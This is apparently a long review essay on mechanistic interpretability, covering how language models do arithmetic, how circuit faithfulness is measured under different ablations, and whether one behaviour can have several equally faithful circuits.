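The AI Frontiers commentary proposes working from the top down, through representation engineering. Researchers look for a pattern of activity across many units that goes with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken the pattern to change the model's behaviour. They have used this method to make models more honest and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. The commentary adds that models often behave much as before when researchers delete whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single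 part.

The commentary's own objection applies here too, because a single pattern for honesty compresses the model even more than a circuit does and could miss just as many rare cases. Strengthening the pattern shows that it affects what the model says, but doesn't show how the model distinguishes true statements from false ones. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but an explanation also needs an account of how later parts of the network use the pattern, like the one in the line-breaking study.

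### Too much for one head

In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Yarkoni points out that neuroscientists who say nobody understands the brain could talk for weeks about the region they study. He suspects they mean that they can think of questions whose answers they couldn't piece together even from a library containing everything known about the brain. If so, more research may not help. Yarkoni calculates that knowledge growing by 3.5% a year would increase a thousandfold in 200 years, but no one person could absorb it all.

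Some questions may also have no simple answer. People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, and researchers have spent over a century looking for the cause of this pattern, known as the general factor. Yarkoni argues that it would appear even if the tests drew on many unrelated mechanisms, as long as each mechanism helped performance. The correct explanation would then be a long list of mechanisms, which would seem incomplete to a scientist looking for one cause.

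He imagines a future AI telling a neuroscientist how its mind works. The AI describes how its networks grow, what limits their connections and how it learned language. The neuroscientist keeps asking for the core principle. The AI finally replies that there isn't one in the sense he means, and that he would need to hold several thousand pieces of information in mind at once to follow the real explanation.

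Yarkoni thus rejects the first step of Lillicrap and Kording's argument as a standard for science, because an explanation can be correct and complete even if nobody can hold all of it in mind. His practical advice is still close to theirs. In an earlier talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, he suggested that researchers largely set aside the question of what information networks contain and study their architecture and algorithms.

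A feeling of understanding is a poor guide, but researchers can test an explanation without it, by using the explanation to predict what a network will do. Gurnee and colleagues' account of line breaks led them to try inserting "@@", and the result would be evidence for the account even if nobody found the account satisfying.

### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is a useful test of the whole argument because the rules for adding in columns fit on a card. If an explanation of a network has to be long only because the world is full of detail, an explanation of how a network does arithmetic should be short.

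Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, do arithmetic. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" whose answers were single tokens, so the models could not write out any working. Using activation patching, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96. The later MLP blocks did most of the important computation, and about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for it.

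They then plotted each unit's activation against the two numbers in the problem. Many units followed a simple rule. One was active in subtraction problems whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such rule, or heuristic. They concluded that the model adds up the effects of a "bag of heuristics" rather than running a single algorithm or memorising the answers.

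A simplified example shows how this can produce the right answer. Suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds 1 to the score of every number that fits it. One rule is a range taken from the study, and the other two are invented.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
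| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No other number scores 3, so the three rules together pick out 158, though none of them could do so alone.

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the units for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell more on problems that fitted the heuristic than on those that didn't. On average it fell by 29 percentage points from 95%, as one would expect if other rules still supported the right answer. They also used each problem's numbers and answer to choose units whose rules applied to it. Ablating these units reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of units whose rules didn't apply.

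The account explained the model's mistakes less well. The researchers had guessed that the model fails when too few heuristics apply, but on average more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong, and they contributed slightly less to the right answer. So someone who knew which heuristics applied to a problem still couldn't tell whether the model would solve it. They would also need to know how much each one contributed, which makes the description very long.

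This supports Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion but not their reason for it. The model used a long method even though a short one exists for the task. Training rewards correct predictions, and a large collection of rough rules can be good enough. Nikankin and colleagues followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through most of its training and found that its heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

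### The search for a carry

Other researchers have found more order in the same kind of model. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics. On the algorithm side, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forwards. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the model adds two numbers by combining their helices into one for the sum.

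These findings may partly describe the same thing. Position around the helix represents remainders and position along it represents size, and Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics include both remainders and ranges. In the modular addition network, a single unit gave the same output for several different sums, and the method became clear only when researchers studied many units together. A researcher who had studied those units one by one might have called them heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, based on what people can recognise.

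Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of units for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. In their example, the model correctly answered 347 + 231 with 578. When they replaced the activations of the ones group with those from 261 + 512, which equals 773, only the last digit changed, and the answer became 573. In the smaller of two Llama models, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer to addition problems 51% of the time for ones, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the larger model.

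This method is structured and can be stated in a sentence, but the groups included about 60% of the MLP units in each layer. The main experiments also avoided carrying, the step that makes column addition more than a set of separate sums.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, proposed a compact account of carrying. They studied a model with four billion weights as it added three ten-digit numbers, and concluded that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down, rather than treating the carry as a whole number throughout. The carry potential for a column is a tenth of the total of the digits in the next column to the right, plus a hundredth of the total in the column after that, and so on.

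In the sum 194 + 293 + 112, the tens add up to 19 and the ones to 9, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.9 + 0.09 = 1.99. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and the answer correctly begins with 4 + 1 = 5. If the model's estimate is too high by 0.02, it rounds down to 2 instead, and the answer begins with 6. When the carry potential is 1.5, an error that small does not change the carry. The account predicts that mistakes will usually be off by one and will cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues observed this pattern. The bag of heuristics did not provide this kind of prediction about mistakes.

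It is less clear that the model uses the carry in this way. Wen and colleagues could read the relevant quantities from the model's activations and use them to correct its answers, but this shows only that the activations contain the information. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change the carry inside another model, Olmo-3-7B, using pairs of problems in which a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap gave the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of 64 tests, and ordinary activation patching never did. According to Dalton, no earlier study had found a representation that changes the digits of an answer and also updates the carry correctly.

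Dalton's failure to find a representation of the carry doesn't prove that none exists. The model may store the carry in a form that Dalton's methods miss, or the experiments may have changed the wrong layers or positions. The model was also writing out its working, so the text could record the carry. Dalton found that blocking attention to statements about carrying changed later predictions more than blocking attention to random passages did, at least in the fully trained version of the model.

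Training can produce a carry in some networks. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit one in a small model trained on multiplication with a suitable text format. According to the paper, this is consistent with the results from large language models, whose training data never forced them to carry systematically.

Even a bag of heuristics can have some general structure. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models used many of the same units for a calculation whether it was written in symbols, as a word problem or in Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these units' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific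 and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that a model can use heuristics and exact computation side by side.

### Explaining one behaviour at a time

Most researchers who study circuits don't expect to describe everything a model contains. They would deny step 2, the claim that a description has to perform about as well as the whole network. The clock account of modular addition and the account of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" are both short and informative, although neither would help anyone build a chatbot. Similarly, a commentator can explain why a Go program captured some stones without being able to state its whole strategy.

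A partial explanation of a network may leave out the important part. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion among researchers, one participant estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would predict text only as well as GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor. Everything that made GPT-4 more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, could be in the unexplained 2%. Another participant answered that the difference probably comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. Researchers could then study those places directly if they could find them.

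A model that does a million different things might have a one-paragraph explanation for each, but the full collection would be as far beyond any one reader as Yarkoni's library. That would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to be sure that the model had no dangerous behaviours, though little to someone with a question about a single behaviour.

### Explanatory optimism

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists as a key assumption of mechanistic interpretability that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a broader form of this assumption as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind,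 and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids, so the principle doesn't require an explanation that one person can hold in mind all at once.

The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but which people can never grasp, however well someone explains them. Lillicrap and Kording's worry is different, because each fact about balloons is easy to understand and the difficulty is how many there are. A single alien concept would be an obstacle even in a small network.

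Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view of learning also conflicts with step 3, that most of what makes a network capable doesn't compress. A network that succeeds on new data must have found regularities in its training data, and regularities can be compressed. They want to explain this success, so a list of memorised facts about balloons would not count against them.

But a network needn't represent a regularity in the world in its short form. Column addition is a short way to add, yet Llama 3 answers many addition problems correctly by a method that looks much longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks may memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics. They don't argue that their principle is true, but they say that the field depends on at least the weak form and that researchers should reconsider their direction if someone refutes it.

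### What the training recipe leaves open

Someone can accept that a trained network has no compact description and still reject step 6, the advice to explain its architecture, objective and learning rule instead. Two chatbots can share all three and still behave differently because they learned from different text. Lillicrap and Kording include the training data in their account of where a network comes from, but they say that nobody can communicate it in full. The difference between the two chatbots therefore comes from something nobody can state briefly.

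Knowing how a network was trained can also lead researchers to expect the wrong mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues knew how language models learn, but had not expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to plan its rhymes in advance.

Knowing how networks were trained helps explain why they differ. A small model trained on multiplication in a suitable format learned to carry, while training on ordinary text may never have required language models to do so. A developer could use this to decide how to train the next model. But someone relying on an existing model for an unusually long sum needs to know how that model will handle the carry, and they can't learn this from how it was trained.

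## Does a circuit reproduce the behaviour it is said to explain?

Even if a behaviour has a short explanation, a particular circuit may not provide it. The main evidence for the IOI circuit was that GPT-2 small kept 87% of its preference for the right name when Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit. Other researchers have since run similar tests on this circuit and several others, and small changes to the test often gave very different results.

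### Scoring a circuit

A common definition of faithfulness is

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score).

The score is usually the average logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The fully ablated score is the model's score with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit only matches that score, and 1 means it matches the full model's. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that faithfulness can also rise above 1, if the circuit outperforms the model, or fall below 0.

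Suppose a full model scores 3.6. A researcher replaces all activations outside the circuit with their averages, and the circuit scores 3.1. Replacing activations throughout the whole model in the same way gives 0.4, so the circuit's faithfulness is (3.1 − 0.4) / (3.6 − 0.4) = 0.84. The researcher then repeats the test with activations from a different prompt instead of averages, which is called resampling. The same circuit now scores 1.2 and the fully ablated model scores −0.2, so faithfulness falls to (1.2 + 0.2) / (3.6 + 0.2) = 0.37.

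Real circuits behave like this too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the published IOI circuit in three ways. It scored 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with resampling. With replacement values that they had trained to keep the output close to the full model's, it scored 0.906. (The original 87% is a simpler ratio, with no baseline subtracted.)

Wang and colleagues added two criteria besides faithfulness because a circuit can score perfectly on it and still leave out half of the mechanism. They imagine a model with two identical circuits running side by side, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one will measure a faithfulness of 1.

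Completeness means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures it by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. The score should fall to the fully ablated level, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. If the model has two identical circuits and the researcher has found only one, ablating it leaves the score unchanged, which shows that something is missing. Wang and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the circuit and the full model should still have similar scores after you remove any set of parts from both.

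Minimality means the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Parts that do the same job look unnecessary when removed one at a time, so Wang and colleagues tested whether removing a part matters once some others are gone. Every head in the IOI circuit had an effect in this test, though for some it was only about 1% of the model's score.

The circuit did less well on completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed heads at random, or a whole class at a time, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some that left the scores 3.09 apart, 87% of the model's original score. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its score was 0.1 from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they published. The simpler circuit was therefore more faithful, but random removals easily showed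 that it was incomplete.

### How the ablation changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in, among other things, whether they ablated whole components or single connections, what they replaced the ablated activations with, and whether they treated each position in the text separately.

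Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the IOI circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than using averages, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than respecting the positions the circuit specifies. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions, so the test that best matches their claim ablates connections and respects positions. On that test, the circuit's median score was well over 100% of the full model's, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.

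The result also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. In an invented example, the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit does so by 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or about 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same upward shift in the real data.

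Some of these choices are avoidable mistakes, such as testing a circuit made of connections by ablating whole heads, but others have no right answer. Miller and colleagues show why with a tiny transformer whose correct mechanism is known in advance, because a tool called Tracr produced its weights from a handwritten program. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of the same length. Replacing that connection's value with one from another such input changes nothing, so a researcher who resamples will leave the connection out of the circuit, while a researcher who uses zeros will include it because setting it to zero breaks the program.

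Earlier researchers had included such connections in the correct circuits, then marked down three automatic search methods that used resampling for missing them. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuits and to search for them, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what a circuit explains. Ablating with averages over IOI prompts tests only how the model chooses between names. If zeros were used, the circuit would also have to include whatever makes the model answer with a name. Neither test is better, but a circuit's score on one is little evidence of how it would do on the other. In an extreme case, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampling to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. When averages were used instead, the circuits in two language models got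 nothing right, while the circuit in a third still scored 0.92.

### Formal tests of six circuits

A score of 0.84 or 0.37 also leaves open how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three pass-or-fail tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The circuit could come out ahead on anything from 40% to 60% of prompts.
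- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. If the remainder still does better on the prompts that the model finds easy, it has kept some relevant information.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

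They applied the tests to two Tracr programs and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. Two circuits came from small models: an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument in a Python function's documentation. The other two came from GPT-2 small. They were the IOI circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

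| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | failed | failed | passed |
| IOI | failed | failed | failed |
| Greater-than | failed | failed | failed |

The Tracr results show that a circuit can pass, at least when someone has written the mechanism by hand. Failures are harder to interpret because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored 2 above it on half the prompts and 2 below it on the rest would pass, despite being a much worse description of the model.

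The minimality results are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, without making either circuit less faithful. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head has some effect, because Wang's team tested whole heads after removing others that might do the same job. But the published diagrams of these circuits do contain connections that a reader could ignore.

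### A common benchmark

If every study chooses its own test, nobody can tell whether methods for finding circuits are improving. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed the tasks, the models and the prompts that supply the replacement activations. It also separated two aims that researchers had been mixing up: finding the parts that help the model get the right answer, and finding every part that affects the answer, including those that make it worse.

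The benchmark has a measure for each aim. A method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size. The first measure is the average height of this curve, and higher is better. The second is the curve's average distance from 1, and lower is better. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 rather than 1 improves the first measure and worsens the second.

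On the second measure, the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small, clearly better than the 0.75 from choosing connections at random. On difficult science questions in an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the best score was 0.18, against 0.74 for random choice. The type of ablation still mattered. One method scored 0.03 on IOI when its search used the same kind of replacement as the benchmark's test, and 0.29 when its search used averages.

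These averages mostly reflect large circuits, however, because sizes up to 2% of the connections account for only a fiftieth of the curve. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 2%, and 1 from 5% upwards, would score about 0.03, as well as the best methods did on IOI. So a method can score well on the benchmark without finding a faithful circuit small enough for a person to study.

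Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so that they could check the methods' answers directly. The best method ranked a connection that belonged to the circuit above one that didn't 81% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Researchers have since improved on the benchmark's original methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. There is still no agreed standard for circuits in general, and Barez and colleagues were arguing for one in 2026.

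### Connections that nobody selected

A test can also give a circuit credit for parts it doesn't contain. Suppose a circuit consists of ten connections, each from a different component with fifty outgoing connections. An edge-level test keeps the ten connections and ablates all the others. A source-level test keeps all 500 connections from the ten components, including 490 that aren't in the circuit.

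In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that most circuit studies test whole components, and they measured how much difference this makes. They used five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and a task in which the model has to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. For each model, they found circuits under five conditions and kept the connections common to all five. In the smallest model, these shared connections were 22 percentage points more accurate when tested by whole components (source-level) than by individual connections (edge-level), and in the largest model the gap was 85 points.

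The 85 points are for the common core in one model, which is an incomplete circuit by design. Even in the edge-level test, the complete circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. But a source-level test can make a bad circuit look nearly as good as a complete one, because it restores the missing connections.

Miller and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on IOI, where the circuit scored higher when they ablated single connections. The extra connections from a chosen component can probably raise or lower the score, depending on the task. In both cases, a researcher who claims that particular connections carry out a behaviour has to test those connections and no others.

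### The case for partial circuits

Defenders of circuits can accept nearly all of this. Miller and colleagues themselves treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any interpretation is an approximation that misses some of what the model does. A circuit that leaves out some of the model's behaviour can still be useful for some purposes.

There is good evidence that the published circuits aren't arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three strict tests, but Shi and colleagues found both more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from elsewhere in the model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent whether something is alive, found that replacing just the 20 most important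 connections reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested. The circuits that could do the task alone often had many more connections.

A researcher can use those 20 connections to decide where to start looking, but not to determine what the model computes there. The IOI circuit is arguably more informative, because Wang and colleagues used it to correctly predict that repeating both names would cause mistakes.

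Whether a partial circuit is enough depends on what it leaves out. A circuit that misses a little on every prompt may still be a fair description of the model's method. That is harder to say of a circuit that works on most prompts but fails completely on a few.

### What an average score hides

Two circuits can have the same average faithfulness but behave differently on individual prompts. In a hypothetical example, both have a faithfulness of 0.84. The first has 84% of the model's preference for the right name on every prompt, so it always chooses the same name as the model. The second matches the model exactly on 84 prompts out of 100 and has no preference on the other 16.

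On the IOI task, Miller and colleagues found that scores varied greatly between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Those extreme scores arise partly because the formula divides by the difference between the full model's logits for the two names, which can be close to zero. The spread in the middle is more worrying, because it means that some of the circuit's average success comes from opposite errors cancelling out.

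uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for the worst cases. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activations and measured how far the circuit's probabilities for the next word were from the model's, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The IOI circuit averaged 5.15, but its worst case was 14.64. The worst cases were ordinary sentences, and many involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in such sentences. The docstring circuit had a similar problem. When the replacement activations came from a function with an argument called "file", it tended to predict "file", even though the word didn't appear in the prompt.

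Their test was harsh, since the replacements could come from a sentence about a different place and object, while the original researchers had mostly changed only the names. But under the same test, the greater-than circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. This circuit had failed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, so it apparently contains many unnecessary connections but still reliably predicts the model's answer.

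Average scores are an especially poor test of whether a circuit explains the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model over 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues examined the mistakes separately and found that the published circuit reproduced only 15.2% of them, in the same test that gave it a faithfulness of 0.956. With resampling, its faithfulness was much lower, but it reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes.

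Circuits can reproduce a model's mistakes less reliably than its correct answers, partly because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change which one it picks. Comparing mistakes only with equally close correct answers shrank the gap on some tasks, but the gap remained for every IOI circuit tested. It also appears when mistakes are common. One model got 38% of a set of science questions wrong, and a circuit with 1% of its connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

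Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the IOI circuit was missing. They made 63 additions, restoring the outputs of some omitted heads at particular positions, and tested the enlarged circuit on new prompts. The share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind never raised this share of mistakes above 41.3%. Pushing the circuit towards the wrong name, enough to lose the same number of correct answers, raised it to only 20.4%.

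Many of the recovered mistakes depended on the object in the sentence. For 107 of the 137 new ones, the researchers restored the right name by replacing the information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have taken from "snack". This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's observation about kisses and necklaces. The object evidently influences GPT-2 small, although it shouldn't matter to who receives it and has no role in Wang and colleagues' account.

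The same experiment also supports the original account. The object had much of its effect through the S-inhibition heads, which normally reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the signal from these heads to the name movers, the published circuit made 120 of the 137 mistakes. Wang and colleagues had found the heads that choose the name but missed some of what influences the choice.

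High average faithfulness can also hide the fact that a circuit combines unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuits they found for each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks needed different parts. Something similar can happen within one task. A circuit they found using questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

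Finally, Rai and colleagues say that researchers generally choose the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness score, often 80%. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that, for IOI in a normally trained model, faithfulness levelled off after 85–90%, and getting close to 100% took a much larger circuit. The last few per cent can therefore involve more connections than everything before them. Explaining why the model usually answers "Mary" may not require those connections, but some of the reasons it occasionally answers "John" lie in parts that the published circuit left out.

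## Is there only one circuit for a behaviour?

Searches can find several circuits for the same behaviour that score equally well and have hardly any connections in common. Researchers who find a faithful circuit usually call it *the* circuit for that behaviour, but when there are several, it is unclear whether any of them explains what the model does.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible explanation. One network computed exclusive-or using two hidden layers of three units each. They tried every combination of units and connections and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in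 total.

One circuit can have two interpretations. For example, suppose the first layer has two units, *p* = *A* + 2*B* and *q* = 2*A* + *B*. Later layers divide *p* + *q* by 3 to get the number of inputs that are on, then apply the counting rule from the earlier exclusive-or network.

| Inputs on | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *A* only | 1 | 2 |
| *B* only | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

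If we count a unit as on when it exceeds 1.5, *p* means *B* and *q* means *A*. The first layer then passes on the inputs, and the later layers do all the logic. But if we count *p* as on above 0.5 and *q* as on above 2.5, *p* means "at least one input is on" and *q* means "both inputs are on". The first layer then does most of the logic, and the later layers only check that *p* is on and *q* is off. Both interpretations give the right output for all four inputs.

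Patching can distinguish the two interpretations. In a run with only *A* on, we can replace *p* with 2, its value when only *B* is on. The first interpretation predicts an output of 0, because both inputs now seem to be on, while the second predicts 1. The network outputs 4/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0.67, which is closer to 1. If we replace *p* with 3 instead, the predictions stay the same, but the network outputs 0.33, which is closer to 0. Each interpretation fails one of the tests because the network adds amounts rather than combining yes-or-no answers.

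Méloux and colleagues also tried a stricter method based on swaps like these. They started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units that matched its intermediate steps, so that swapping values in the network had the same effect as swapping them in the algorithm. They tested only two algorithms on the exclusive-or network but found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The first count is somewhat inflated, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit. But when the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. Language models have far more units but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to say what these results imply for them.

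Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can test every subset of a small group of units. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) did this for models from three families on ordinary questions. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling also gave completely conflicting results for the same units.

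### Pushing a search away from its first answer

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that do the same task in GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 connections when each attention head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. Their method gives every connection an adjustable score. Training changes these scores until the high-scoring connections can do the task alone, with all the others set to zero. Training also rewards circuits that are small and whose removal makes the rest of the model fail at the task.

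After finding a first circuit *R*, they search again with an additional penalty proportional to

(sum of *k*(*e*) over all connections *e* in *R*) / (number of connections in the model),

where *k*(*e*) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the search favours keeping connection *e*. Connections outside *R* add nothing to the penalty. If an old connection and a new one are equally useful, the search therefore prefers the new one.

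For the IOI task, Chen and colleagues found two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289, that shared only 96. Each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. When they removed either circuit from the model, accuracy dropped to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. They found similar pairs for the other tasks they tried, with each circuit sharing between 5% and 11% of its connections with the other.

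The overlap of 96 connections is about twice the 46 that two random sets of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. In 20 runs with the overlap penalty, the circuits used 7,382 different connections in total, and 11 appeared in every circuit. Twenty random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. Those 11 connections alone were enough for the model to choose the right name on over 90% of prompts.

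Chen and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the same task must have several faithful circuits with little overlap. To see how this can happen, suppose that 20 connections each add 0.2 to the lead of "Mary" over "John", so the full model has a lead of 4. Any ten of them give a lead of 2, which is enough for the right answer, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten. Some of these circuits share no connections, even though the model has only one process, which adds up all 20 contributions. Chen and colleagues conclude that computation in language models is more distributed than researchers assume when they look for a single circuit.

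In this case "distributed" is a definite claim. In the example, it implies that removing any one connection will reduce the lead by 0.2, and that no small set of connections is essential. Green's historian could not have derived such a prediction from his 72 hidden units.

But some of the variety arises because the circuits are required to reproduce so little of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI search with a different method that also trains scores. Some pairs of circuits shared as little as 6% of their connections when they only had to favour the right name, but every pair shared at least 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

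### Three connections that do most of the task

Chen and colleagues then reduced the 11 common connections to three. The input feeds the first MLP block, that block feeds the value input of one attention head (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), and the head writes to the output. When they set every other connection to zero, the model still chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

They might do this as follows. The head has no input from which to compute queries and keys, so its attention can't depend on the text and must be uniform. It therefore attends to "John" twice and "Mary" once. Wang and colleagues had already identified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. If it lowers a name's logit once for each occurrence, it lowers "John" more than "Mary", leaving "Mary", the right answer, with the higher logit.

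In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary", so it works against the right answer. Silencing the rest of the model changed what the head did. If this account is correct, the search found a method that GPT-2 small could use but normally doesn't.

Optimised searches are especially prone to this problem. The search has about 32,500 switches to set, so Green's complaint about degrees of freedom applies to it. Earlier researchers had found that optimising the choice of which connections to keep can produce surprisingly capable subnetworks even when the weights are random. For this reason, *Break It Down* (2023) repeated its search for subnetworks that carry out parts of a task on randomly initialised models. If the search succeeds there too, the subnetworks are little evidence of what the model learned in training. The same comparison would be useful for IOI.

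Chen and colleagues argue that even the three connections aren't essential. In the full model, removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three lie on a single path, and removing one is enough to block it, so the large effect of removing a second must come from other paths that use the same connections.

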